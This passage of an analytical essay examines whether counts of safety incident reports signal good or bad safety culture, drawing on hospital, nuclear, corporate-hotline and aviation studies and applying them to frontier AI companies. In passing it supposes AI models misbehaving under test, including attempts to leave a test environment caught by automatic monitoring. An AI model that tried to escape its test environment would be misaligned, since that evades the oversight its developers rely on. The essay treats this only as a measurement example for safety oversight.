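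Studies disagree on whether minor and severe incidents have the same causes. Yorio and Moore cite one that found distinct causes and another that found the same ones. The evidence against a constant ratio is stronger. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* found that the proportions of minor, moderate and severe outcomes varied markedly between studies of medication errors, and that they shifted systematically in British road accident data. Even in the mines, whether the data fit the triangle depended on how the researchers defined severity. Under the official categories, injuries that led to no lost working days predicted deaths slightly better than injuries that did, the opposite of what the triangle implies.

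People are much more likely to leave a near miss unrecorded than a death, so the recorded ratio of near misses to deaths changes whenever staff become more or less willing to report. At British Airways, severe reports fell even though total filings had risen. Someone relying on Heinrich's ratio would have expected severe events to increase.

A weaker claim still holds, that more near misses of a given kind raise the chance of a serious accident of that kind. A rising count is therefore worth investigating, but it isn't enough to calculate how many disasters to expect.

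### Seventy-eight nursing units

The hazard view also needs evidence that better-run groups record fewer events when staff do the recording. Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) provide some in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*. They surveyed nurses in ten Catholic hospitals in five American states between December 2003 and June 2004, and received usable answers from 1,033 of 2,043 nurses and from the managers of 78 units.

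Their measure of culture was the *safety organizing scale*, nine statements that nurses rate from 1 to 7 for how true they are. The statements describe what nurses do rather than how they feel about the hospital, such as talking about mistakes and ways to learn from them, spending time identifying activities they do not want to go wrong, and telling the nurse on the next shift what to look out for. In two more items, nurses rated whether their unit's manager was fair and had integrity. Each manager reported whether most of the unit's patients were on care pathways, which are standard protocols for treating a condition.

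The outcome was the number of medication errors in the hospital's incident reporting system over the following six months. The average was 12 per unit, with wide variation. Vogus and Sutcliffe adjusted for the number of beds, the type of unit, staffing and the nurses' experience and education. They found:

| Feature of the unit | Coefficient | What it means for recorded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety organizing, one point higher | −0.34 | About 29% fewer |
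| Trust in manager, one point higher | +0.20 | About 22% more |
| Most patients on care pathways | −0.04 | No clear difference |

Most units scored close to 5 on safety organizing, so a whole point is a large difference. A more typical difference of a third of a point goes with about 11% fewer errors, or between one and two fewer in six months.

The effect of safety organizing depended strongly on the other two features. Safety organizing went with a steeper fall in recorded errors where nurses trusted their manager or the unit used care pathways extensively. Among units with high safety organizing, those with high trust had about one fewer error than those with less trust, and those with extensive care pathways had about three fewer than those without. Judging by the published coefficients, safety organizing made little difference where trust was low, and may even have gone with slightly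 more recorded errors.

Vogus and Sutcliffe attribute this to nurses' ability to act on what they learn. If nurses trust their manager, they can discuss an error and then change how the unit works. A care pathway makes clear who should do what, so a departure from it is easier to notice and correct.

They also find it intuitively appealing that a good safety culture should produce more reports, but say that most empirical studies show the opposite. They add that if recorded errors were a sign of health, units with many of them should also do well on other measures. In their own data, managers rated quality of care lower in units with more recorded errors. Earlier studies had linked a better safety climate to fewer back injuries among nurses, and better safety organizing to fewer patient falls, which are especially good evidence because they are hard to overlook.

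The paper advises caution in treating its results as error rates, because earlier research had found that error reporting systems captured only 5–15% of medication errors. This is a serious weakness, since small differences in the share of errors each unit recorded could produce the differences the paper found. If one unit recorded 10% of its errors and another 9%, the second would seem to have 10% fewer errors even if the true numbers were equal.

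### Why the sign differs from Edmondson's

Edmondson found more recorded errors in better-led units, while Vogus and Sutcliffe found fewer in better-organised ones. This is more puzzling because Edmondson's relation was strongest for errors known only from voluntary reports, and Vogus and Sutcliffe had only voluntary reports. If candour always raised the number of reports more than prevention lowered it, their study should have clearly shown more reported errors in better-organised units.

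Chance may account for some of the disagreement, since Edmondson had eight units and the later study had 78. But the studies also measured different things. Edmondson's strongest results were for staff ratings of the manager and the team. The nearest equivalent in the later study is trust in the manager, and its coefficient is positive, as Edmondson would have predicted. Safety organizing includes talking about mistakes, but it also includes planning, handing over information and using the right person's skills, all of which should prevent errors. So the two studies may agree that trust leads people to record more errors, while the later one also reflects the effect of good working habits on how many errors occur. That would fit the idea that "safety culture" is two traits, candour and discipline. The evidence is only suggestive, because trust had almost no correlation with recorded errors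 (0.04) before adjustment.

The definition of an error may also matter. Vogus and Sutcliffe counted an error when a patient did not get the right drug, at the right time, in the right dose and by the right route. If a nurse corrects a wrong dose before giving it, that is not an error under this definition. A unit that gets better at catching mistakes will then have fewer errors, though it may have more near misses to discuss. Edmondson's count included errors that could have harmed a patient but did not. If an AI company counts concerns and near misses along with harmful events, getting better at catching problems might raise its total while reducing harmful events.

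### When the report goes to the regulator

In all of these studies, staff reported inside their own organisation or to researchers working there. A report to a regulator can mean something different. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts *allegations*, which are unverified claims that something is wrong at a site it regulates. Staff at a nuclear plant can also go to their manager, the plant's corrective action programme or an employee concerns programme. Someone who goes to the NRC may have tried these first, or may have been afraid to.

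For this reason the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* treats a large number of allegations from people on site as a possible sign of a "chilled" work environment, where staff believe their employer suppresses or discourages safety concerns. It doesn't treat the number as a direct measure of hazard. The number would be a poor measure, because the agency substantiated only about 22% of reactor-related concerns over five years.

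The NRC adjusts for the size of the workforce before deciding which sites to examine. In 2024 the median reactor site had three allegations. The NRC examined a two-unit site if it had more than three times the median, which meant at least ten. The threshold was lower for smaller sites and higher for larger ones, and two sites reached theirs.

At the St. Lucie nuclear plant in Florida, allegations rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. Ten of the concerns were about a chilling effect. An NRC team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled environment, in which most operators would not raise a nuclear safety concern through their chain of command. Twelve people in other departments said they felt free to speak up, but most of them were hesitant to use the employee concerns programme. The Tributary, a Florida news outlet,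 reported that some staff passed their concerns through a union representative because they feared the company might record their IP addresses if they filed anonymous complaints online.

The fear was real, but whether the plant had also become more dangerous is less clear. The NRC (2025) concluded that St. Lucie operated safely throughout 2024, and its owner, Florida Power & Light, cites its top safety rating. The Tributary reports that shutdowns rose that year and that inspectors found two mechanical problems management had left unaddressed for years, one of which led to an emergency shutdown. Fear and faults can easily occur together, because faults that nobody dares to report tend to go unrepaired.

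The other site was Quad Cities in Illinois, where allegations rose from 3 to 11. Inspectors spoke to 179 people there and judged the environment adequate. The count worked reasonably well as a reason to send inspectors, but treating it as a verdict would have been wrong for Quad Cities, since only the first site had a serious problem with fear.

A low number of allegations isn't conclusive either. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* lists only two for St. Lucie in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. Staff might have regained confidence in their managers or given up on the regulator. The count doesn't show which, but inspectors also interviewed 29 people there in March 2025 and found no new problems with safety culture.

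Internal and external reports are more informative when considered together. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests comparing the number and trend of allegations with those of concerns that staff raise internally, and watching the percentage that are anonymous. It warns that no single indicator is enough. Imagine two companies whose staff each raise 50 concerns in a year. At the first, 48 go to managers and two to a regulator, while at the second, 20 go to managers and 30 to the regulator. Staff at the second company seem to trust their managers much less. At an AI company, the external count would have to include concerns that staff take to the press.

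Internal and external reports can rise together, because a serious problem can increase both. At St. Lucie, the plant's own concerns programme received more concerns from the operations department in the same year that allegations to the NRC rose. A fall in external reports together with a rise in internal ones is therefore better evidence of growing trust than either change alone.

### Checking for hazard before giving praise

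The simple version of the hazard view, that fewer reports mean fewer problems, fails when people are afraid to report. At the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, separate investigations by the owner, a contractor and the regulator found that safety problems had accumulated because workers feared retaliation for reporting them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017). The NRC fined the owner $2.1 million, a record at the time. A low number of internal reports while those problems were accumulating would have wrongly suggested that the plant had few of them.

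The view is right, though, that nobody should praise a rising count before checking whether the hazard has risen too. Suppose that flags under OpenAI's new procedure for suspected misalignment double in a year. Staff may have become more willing to use the procedure, the company may have tested twice as many models, or the models may have misbehaved more often. Dividing by the number of models tested would account for the extra testing. To distinguish greater willingness to report from more misbehavior, the company could look at events that enter its records without anyone deciding to report them, such as attempts to leave a test environment that automatic monitoring catches. These would serve the same purpose as roof falls in the mining data, provided that the monitoring itself had not changed. The company could also look at severity, as British Airways did. If serious events have increased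 along with the flags, the company has a growing problem, even if its staff have also become more candid.

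## The case that report counts cannot compare organisations

Sceptics think differences in recording hide any difference in safety between the two companies that the counts of 40 and 10 might reflect. They accept that a single report can be very valuable, because someone can investigate it and fix the fault, but they think nobody should use the totals to rank organisations.

Sceptics have less to prove than people who read a high count as good or bad news. They only need to show that capture rates (the share of events that get reported) vary a lot and are unknown, not that they vary more than event rates. They would still be wrong if organisations with more reports reliably had less harm, or reliably had more, because a regulator could then use the count for ranking without understanding why it worked.

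### Ten years of reports from English hospitals

The largest test of this kind is *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015). English regulators were using hospital trusts' reporting rates to assess their safety, and the paper tested whether the rates were suitable for that purpose. It used the national reporting system that Hutchinson and colleagues had studied in its first years. Between January 2003 and May 2013 the system received 5,879,954 reports from 148 acute hospital trusts, including 66,931 in 2003–2005 and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. About 70% described incidents that did no harm, and the reporters judged that 0.9% had caused severe harm or death.

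Howell and colleagues compared trusts using data from 2011, when the median trust had 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. They expected trusts with lower mortality, more satisfied patients and less litigation to report more. The reporting rate had a correlation of −0.01 with a standardised index of deaths within 30 days of discharge, and 0.09 with patients' ratings of their care. Neither correlation was significant. Trusts with high reporting rates also didn't differ clearly from the rest in size, teaching status, or the number of doctors and nurses per bed.

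With this many trusts, a true correlation with mortality stronger than about 0.17 in either direction is unlikely. Hutchinson and colleagues had also found no link with mortality, which could have been because the system was new, but that explanation was much weaker by 2011.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the result. First, mortality is a blunt measure here too. Howell and colleagues cite research in which the mortality index was only weakly related to the share of deaths that better care could have avoided. Second, most trusts had similar reporting rates. The middle half differed by no more than about two reports per 100 admissions, so the study is mostly about modest differences and is less informative about a fourfold difference like the one between 40 reports and 10.

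Howell and colleagues also compared reporting rates with what staff said in the national NHS survey.

| What staff said | Correlation with the trust's reporting rate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | Yes |
| The trust tells staff about incidents | 0.23 | Yes |
| Staff hear about changes made after reports | 0.20 | Yes |
| They reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 | Yes |
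| The trust keeps reports confidential | 0.17 | Yes |
| The trust acts to prevent further incidents | 0.13 | No |
| They saw an incident in the last month | 0.09 | No |
| The trust treats staff involved in incidents fairly | 0.07 | No |
| The trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | Yes |

This fits the view that reports are a sign of health better than the view that they are a sign of trouble. If reporting rates mainly reflected how much went wrong, trusts where more staff had seen an incident should have had clearly higher rates, and they didn't. Encouragement, feedback and confidentiality were all more strongly correlated with the rate, but the correlations are similar enough that chance could explain much of the difference between them.

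The correlations are also all small. If someone compared two random trusts and guessed that the one with the higher reporting rate encourages reporting more, a correlation of 0.26 would make the guess right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The true relation may be somewhat stronger, because the survey is imperfect (the median trust had only 399 respondents). But a regulator who ranked trusts' cultures by their reporting rates would still put many pairs in the wrong order.

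The paper's abstract and tables are inconsistent on litigation. According to the abstract, hospitals where staff reported more incidents had fewer litigation claims. In the tables, the correlation between claims per bed and the total reporting rate is −0.15, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about one time in eight. Adjusting for staffing, mortality and other factors weakens the link further. For reports of harm, the coefficient is positive and significant, so trusts with more claims had more of these reports. Howell and colleagues suggest that staff may report harm when they expect the patient to sue, to put their account on record. A simpler explanation is that harm leads to both reports and claims. Under either explanation, the study does not give good evidence that trusts with more reports get sued less.

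A hospital's mix of staff and departments also affects what it records. Reports from pharmacies had about three times the odds of describing an incident without harm, perhaps because checking prescriptions is part of a pharmacist's job. Doctors had about three times the odds of other staff of reporting a death, though they filed fewer reports overall. Trusts with more doctors per bed had fewer reports of harm. Howell and colleagues think having more doctors may make care safer, but if doctors file fewer reports than nurses, the same pattern could appear without any difference in safety. Only 16% of reports recorded the type of staff member who filed them, too few to tell which explanation is right.

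Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to assess hospital safety. They would rather have hospitals report a few tightly defined kinds of incident nationally, and study the written descriptions in the other reports to learn why things go wrong.

### How much never gets reported

Researchers can estimate a hospital's capture rate by searching patients' records for harm and checking how many of the events they find are in the reporting system. Howell and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Sari and colleagues, who did this in England and found that the system had captured only about 5% of the errors that harmed patients.

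The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services has done the same for patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In 2012, its *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* put the capture rate at 14%. Hospital administrators told the inspector general that staff had not perceived 61% of the harmful events as reportable, and that the other 25% were events staff commonly report but had not reported on that occasion.

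If the administrators were right, most of the missing reports were never filed because staff didn't think there was anything to report, and fear and reluctance explain only a minority. This weakens the case for using the count to measure candour, since completely candid staff would still have left out most of what the reviewers found. Failing to notice harm is often a sign of a poor safety culture too, as when staff regard preventable injuries as normal, but sometimes the hospital has chosen a narrower definition.

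A newer report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions. Reviewers had found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. In 2023, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals had missed 49% of them, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%.

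The newer figure is much higher than 14%, but it also includes events that hospitals caught through other surveillance systems, according to the HHS OIG memo that accompanied the report. In *Adverse Events*, an overview of its work, HHS OIG describes the results as similar to those from more than a decade earlier.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and described them as known complications or side effects. Several hospitals required staff to disclose only events that led to serious injury or death. Staff thought they should have captured just 8% of the missed events.

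If every hospital recorded only 14% of its harm events, report counts would still rank hospitals correctly by how much harm they caused. Comparison fails when capture rates differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to what the regulator wants to know. The inspector general's data suggest that they do, since teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm events against 49% for all hospitals. A teaching hospital could therefore look safer than another hospital that harmed the same number of patients. Someone who treats more reports as a sign of a healthy culture would make a different mistake and conclude that the teaching hospital has the worse culture, when its staff may just define complications differently.

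A low capture rate also makes totals unstable, as with Vogus and Sutcliffe's nursing units. If a hospital starts recording 6% of its events instead of 5%, its reports rise by 20%. The same one-point increase from 80% adds about 1%. The amount of harm, by contrast, seems to change slowly. Reviewers found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008, and HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* puts the figure for October 2018 at about a quarter.

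Outsiders learn of even fewer harm events than hospitals capture. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* covers 94 harm events that hospitals had captured. Fifteen were serious enough that federal or state rules required an external report, but hospitals had reported only five of those. A regulator who compared hospitals by their external reports would mostly be comparing how well they followed the reporting rules.

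### Critics who still want the reports

Some of the strongest criticism of report totals comes from doctors who specialise in patient safety. Kaveh Shojania, who directed the University of Toronto's patient safety centre, said in AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation With…Kaveh G. Shojania, MD* (2011) that data from incident reports are useless in aggregate. Physicians almost never file them. The most common reports at the hospitals where he had worked were probably of patients' falls, and he saw almost no point in reporting those one at a time. Falls are so frequent, and their causes so well known, that a hospital would do better to collect standard data on risk factors such as sedating drugs and poor lighting.

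Shojania considers reports useful for rare, potentially catastrophic events, such as an operation on the wrong leg. A hospital needs to hear of these within a day or two, while the people involved still remember what happened. A total counts such an operation the same as a fall. A hospital could cut its total sharply by moving falls into a separate log, without changing its safety or culture.

A total also doesn't show whether anyone acted on the reports. Ten reports about ten different faults count the same as ten about one fault that nobody has fixed. The second set might come from staff who are very willing to speak up at an organisation that doesn't listen. Reports of a particular fault also tend to increase when a safety team asks people to watch for it, which helps the team find the cause but makes the count an unreliable measure of how often the fault occurs.

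More reports also cost more to handle. The Health Care Blog's *Another look incident reporting systems* (2009) estimated that one hospital spent $1.6 million a year on staff time for writing, reading and acting on them, and that the national bill was about $2.4 billion, mostly for little insight. Shojania thought hospitals were limited less by money than by their ability to fix problems. He said they can raise their reporting rates fairly easily if they push for it, but a serious fix needs the whole hospital's commitment, and he doubted that a hospital would manage even 40 of those a year.

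Robert Wachter, who was interviewing Shojania, asked what he would think of a hospital whose reports had gone up by 30% in a year. Shojania said he certainly didn't believe it had become less safe, and that the rise was probably a sign of greater engagement. But he warned that staff would stop filing reports after a year or two if they never heard back.

This is a judgement from experience rather than a finding, and it compares one hospital with its own past. *What to do with healthcare Incident Reporting Systems*, which Pronovost co-wrote, however, states that these systems cannot measure error rates, compare organisations or measure changes over time. The two positions are compatible if a rise in reports is weak evidence of how engaged staff are and no evidence of how many errors they make, but neither position supports ranking organisations by their report counts.

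### Corporate hotlines and lawsuits

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from outside healthcare. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US public companies to have internal whistleblowing systems. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, obtained data on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 of these companies from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for them. They examined whether companies with more reports went on to have more legal trouble, which would suggest they had more problems, or less, which would suggest that reports let managers deal with problems early.

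Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), their post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives effect sizes for an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. They had three measures of how actively a company used its internal reporting system, one of which was the number of reports.

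| For each standard deviation of additional use | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

They found no evidence that active use of the internal system went with more external reports to regulators.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. The result is persuasive because the obvious confounder would push the association the other way, since serious problems at a company would lead to more reports and more lawsuits.

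Other confounders work the opposite way. Companies that used their systems actively were older and more profitable. Those with weaker corporate governance or more signs of manipulating their earnings used them less. Good management could therefore lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits, without the reports preventing any. Stubben and Welch adjusted for related variables, but some traits, such as managers' honesty, are hard to adjust for. Managers may also worry that a plaintiff will subpoena the reports, so a company that expects to be sued has a reason not to promote its hotline.

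For a company deciding whether to invest in a hotline, it matters a lot whether reports prevent lawsuits. This matters less to a regulator looking for a sign of good management, because if well-run companies have both more reports and fewer lawsuits, the count is such a sign even if the reports achieve nothing.

The link to safety is less direct. About 55% of the reports concerned human resources, such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8% concerned workplace safety. An employee whose harassment complaint gets a fair hearing has less reason to sue, and that alone could produce some of the result. An engineer's report that a model test was inadequate doesn't prevent lawsuits in this way, because the people at risk are mostly outside the company and don't know about the test. Lawsuits and fines also measure harm to the company, which may be very different from harm to everyone else.

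The effects show up clearly across a thousand companies, but they are also much too small for ranking individual ones. Suppose two companies each face about five lawsuits a year, and one is a standard deviation above average in its use of the system while the other is a standard deviation below. At 3.9% fewer lawsuits per standard deviation, we would expect about 4.8 at the first and 5.2 at the second. If lawsuits arise independently, the heavier user would have fewer in only about 55% of the years when the two numbers differed.

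Managers can also deliberately keep the count low. Stubben and Welch, writing for NAVEX Global (2018), said compliance officers had told them that many executive teams had a "goal" of zero reports. A company can easily achieve this by not telling staff that the hotline exists. A high count can also mislead. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory experiment in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, warns that such systems might give a false impression of compliance at a company where misconduct is common.

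### Airlines with more accidents and fewer deaths

A well-known finding about airlines seems to support high counts even more strongly. Barnett and Wang (2000), in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, compared the major US jet airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. For each airline they calculated the probability that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. An accident that killed everyone on board counted as one, an accident that killed a fifth of the passengers counted as 0.2, and they divided the sum by the number of flights. Then they correlated this risk with the airline's rate of events in which nobody died:

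- −0.10 for incidents
- −0.21 for incidents and accidents together
- −0.29 for accidents
- −0.34 for serious accidents

Airlines with more non-fatal problems had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger death. *Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) found a similar pattern across years. Between 1987 and 2006, years with more accidents per departure tended to have a slightly lower death risk, with a correlation of −0.18.

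The pattern doesn't fit the conclusion that airlines which report more are safer. If candour explained the result, the correlation should have been strongest for minor incidents, which a crew could keep quiet about, and weakest for serious accidents, which involve things like substantial damage to the aircraft. Instead, it was weakest for incidents. These events are also largely ones that airlines have to report to the authorities, rather than concerns that staff chose to raise.

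Pilot skill might explain part of it. Barnett describes an Air Canada Boeing 767 that ran out of fuel at cruising altitude in 1983. The pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba with only minor injuries. It counts as a non-fatal accident, but with a less skilled crew it might have been fatal. An airline with very good pilots could therefore have more non-fatal accidents and fewer deaths for the same number of emergencies.

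Chance is an even better explanation. There were few major airlines, and even with ten, a correlation of −0.34 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.4. The death risks were also mostly noise. The large established airlines had only 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million domestic flights between 1987 and 1996. USAir's death risk in that decade was about five times that of the others, but in the decade before it had been about five times lower. Barnett and Wang calculated that even if all the airlines had been equally safe, there was an 11% chance that one of them would have had as large a share of the losses as USAir did.

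*Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a 1990s review of what the US aviation regulator and passengers could learn from safety data, accepts Barnett's correlations but says readers should not take them literally. It ranks eight airlines by death risk in each of three overlapping decades. A different airline ranked safest each time, and those three airlines each ranked in the bottom half in the other two decades. The review also cites a study that found no relation between airlines' incident rates and their accident rates, and another that found no significant relation between near midair collisions and actual ones.

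That last result does not necessarily contradict the mining data, in which near misses predicted deaths. Yorio and Moore had more than 27,000 mines to compare, while midair collisions are so rare that even a real relation would be hard to detect. The airline evidence weakens the claim that an organisation with more non-fatal events must be more dangerous, but it is almost no evidence that such an organisation is safer.

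### From averages to rankings

The hospital and hotline studies conflict less than they seem to. Stubben and Welch found a small average relation across a very large number of companies, which is consistent with the small correlations between reporting rates and staff opinions in English hospitals. Howell and colleagues found no relation with deaths or patient satisfaction, but with 148 trusts they could easily have missed one as weak as the relation Stubben and Welch found with lawsuits.

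On this evidence, a regulator would be wrong to treat a high count as a mark against a company. Across large groups, organisations with more reports did not generally do worse, and public companies with more reports did slightly better. But a weak tendency across a thousand companies has too many exceptions for the regulator to conclude that the company with 40 reports has a better safety culture than the one with 10.

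Among frontier AI companies, it would be hard to show even that reporting rates tend to rise with safety culture. Only twelve companies have published safety frameworks, and with a sample that small, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. In English hospitals, the strongest correlation between reporting rates and staff opinions was 0.26. A study would need roughly 110 companies to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

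Common definitions, which both Howell and colleagues and the US inspector general recommend, would solve only part of the problem. The easiest events to define consistently are conspicuous ones, like roof falls in mines, and counts of those show little about whether staff speak up. To compare willingness to speak up, a regulator would need each company's capture rate, which requires an independent estimate of how many events there were to report.

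## Does willingness to report vary more than the number of events?

An event can fail to reach the reporting system because nobody notices it, or because the people who notice it keep quiet. The capture rate lumps these together, so it helps to separate them. Let N be the number of reportable events in a year. Let d be the chance that someone notices an event and recognises it as reportable, and let w be the willingness to report, the chance that they then report it. The number of reports, R, is then

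R = N × d × w

and d × w is the capture rate. Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation for Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration, drew much the same chain. An occurrence leads to a report only if someone recognises it and intends to report it. Christensen's list of influences includes what the reporter stands to gain, fear of the consequences, whether staff know the system, and how easy it is to use.

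### When a better culture means more reports

A better culture should lower N and raise d and w. Write 1 for the values before an improvement and 2 for the values after it. Reports increase if N₂ × d₂ × w₂ is larger than N₁ × d₁ × w₁, which is the same as

(d₂ × w₂) / (d₁ × w₁) > N₁ / N₂

For reports to rise while events fall, the capture rate has to grow by a larger factor than the number of events shrinks. If events halve, the capture rate must more than double.

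The table applies the formula to four invented companies. A and B are one possible version of the companies with 10 and 40 reports.

| Company | Events (N) | Chance of noticing (d) | Willingness to report (w) | Capture rate | Reports (R) | Events that go unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% | 10 | 190 |
| B | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% | about 16 | about 4 |
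| D | 400 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4% | 16 | 384 |

Suppose a company improves in two stages. In the first, the number of events halves and the share that staff report grows eightfold, so reports quadruple. In the second, events fall to a fifth of their previous number while the share reported only doubles, so reports drop by 60%. A board that had learned from the first stage to welcome more reports would wrongly conclude that the company had got worse in the second.

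C and D are even harder to tell apart. They have almost the same number of reports, but D has 20 times as many events, and its management never hears of 384 of them.

If a company keeps getting safer, the number of reports must eventually fall. Since d and w are probabilities, neither can exceed 1, so there can't be more reports than events. Company B already captures 40% of its events, so its capture rate can grow by a factor of 2.5 at most. Once it has fewer than 40 events a year, it must have fewer than 40 reports, however candid its staff are.

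How soon this happens depends on the starting capture rate. If it is 5%, roughly what Sari and colleagues found for harmful errors in English hospitals, it can rise 20-fold, so reports could double even if events fell by 90%. If it is 50%, near the top of the US inspector general's newer estimate, halving the number of events would cancel out the gain from capturing every one. The prediction that a better culture brings more reports is therefore most plausible for organisations that currently miss most of their events. Frontier AI companies may well be among them, since OpenAI admitted that it had lacked the controls to catch the cases it disclosed in September 2026.

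The figures in the table and the order in which they change are illustrative. If company A had fixed its hazards before improving candour, it might have gone from 200 events to 20 with a capture rate still at 5%. Reports would have fallen from 10 to 1, then risen to 16 only when staff later began to speak up. The ceiling on d and w therefore guarantees that reports eventually fall, but not that they rise first.

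The formula also assumes one report per event, but R can exceed N if five people report the same failed test or someone reports a problem that doesn't exist. It uses an average willingness to report, though people may be more willing to report a trivial event than a serious one. It fits near misses better than concerns, because nobody can count all the worries staff might have had. A company that grows more careful may also ask for reports of increasingly minor events, which raises N without any increase in danger and could keep the number of reports from ever falling.

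### Where the three views part

People who think a high count is healthy believe that, as culture improves, the capture rate rises by a larger factor than the number of events falls, while people who think it means trouble believe the reverse. Sceptics can accept either view, but they point out that N, d and w also differ between organisations for reasons unrelated to culture. One AI company may test more dangerous models, another may have better automatic monitoring, and a third may have a reporting form that takes two minutes to fill in.

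To settle this, researchers need to count events without relying on reports. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared incident reports at two Australian hospitals with medication errors found by auditing records and observing staff. According to Macquarie University, errors occurred in 27.4% of drug administrations, and clinically important errors in 10.2%. Staff had reported none of the clinically important errors. The number of reported incidents was unrelated to the actual error rate. Two hospitals are too few to show how capture rates vary across a health system, but they show that N can be large while R, for an important kind of error, is zero.

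The number of events can also vary widely. In Yorio and Moore's mining data, events without injury were nearly seven times as frequent when the following year had a death as when it didn't. These events are hard to hide, so most of that gap probably reflects a difference in the number of events. Much of that difference may have little to do with culture. A logging firm with excellent safety habits, for example, may still have more injuries than a careless insurance office. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006), a study of 33 companies, notes that earlier research linking strong safety climates to fewer injuries had rarely controlled for how hazardous each industry was.

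Comparing organisations is therefore a poor way to find out how much willingness to report can change on its own. A better way is to study one organisation where protection for reporters changed suddenly while the work stayed the same. Air traffic control is a good example because the danger depends on traffic, staffing, equipment and procedures, which mostly change slowly, whereas a new law or court case can quickly change what controllers fear from reporting.

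### Denmark protects its reporters

A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. In 2000, Danish aviation organisations worried that air traffic controllers were not reporting these incidents because they feared sanctions, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). The article draws on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control. The chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on prime-time television, a parliamentary committee asked for an explanation, and in 2001 Parliament unanimously changed the law.

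The new law required controllers, pilots, mechanics and airports to report a defined range of occurrences, and they could be fined if they didn't. In return, anyone who reported within 72 hours had immunity from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also made it an offence to reveal a reporter's identity. SKYbrary describes it as the only Danish law that guarantees immunity for an otherwise punishable act.

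Naviair received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists.

Reports of losses of separation rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50, and this is the figure to use for willingness to report. The 65-fold increase in total reports is a poor measure of willingness because the 15 earlier reports all seem to have been of losses of separation, while the new rules also covered equipment failures, runway incursions (an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway without permission) and deviations from procedure. Most of the other 930 or so reports described kinds of event that controllers had not been reporting at all.

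Even a threefold increase is large. Nothing in the law could have made aircraft fly closer together, and there is no sign that the danger tripled in a year. If the true number of losses of separation was the same in both years, the formula also limits the share that controllers could have reported before the law changed. Suppose they reported 45 afterwards. If that was all of them, the earlier 15 were a third of the total, and if they left some out, the earlier share was lower.

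It is less clear which part of the reform caused the increase. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, notes that reporting had previously been voluntary, so the reform required controllers to report at the same time as it protected them for doing so. Naviair also wrote to every controller, held briefings to answer their doubts about confidentiality, introduced electronic forms, and set up a department of six that replied to each reporter. The regulator issued guidance on what to report, which should have raised d as well as w. A reader who only wants to know whether the capture rate can triple doesn't need to separate these causes. But someone who reports because the law requires it hasn't necessarily come to trust anyone, so the increase is weaker evidence about culture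 than about reporting.

Pilots' reports increased less, by just over 75%, and some of that may have been a recovery from an earlier fall. Christensen recounts that in 1997 the Danish authority had to reveal the contents of occurrence reports under the country's freedom of information act. Airlines and other operators objected, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. If it stayed there until 2001, a 75% rise would have left it slightly below its 1996 level.

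The halving of reports is in some ways better evidence than the law, because only confidentiality is known to have changed. Danish flying is unlikely to have become twice as safe just as reporters lost their confidentiality.

After the jump in 2001, the number of reports stayed fairly steady. The authority received an average of 308 a month up to March 2007, with a low of 205 and a high of 444. We would expect this pattern from a single change in the rules. If growing danger had caused the increase, the number would probably have kept rising.

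### Runway incursions rise and then fall

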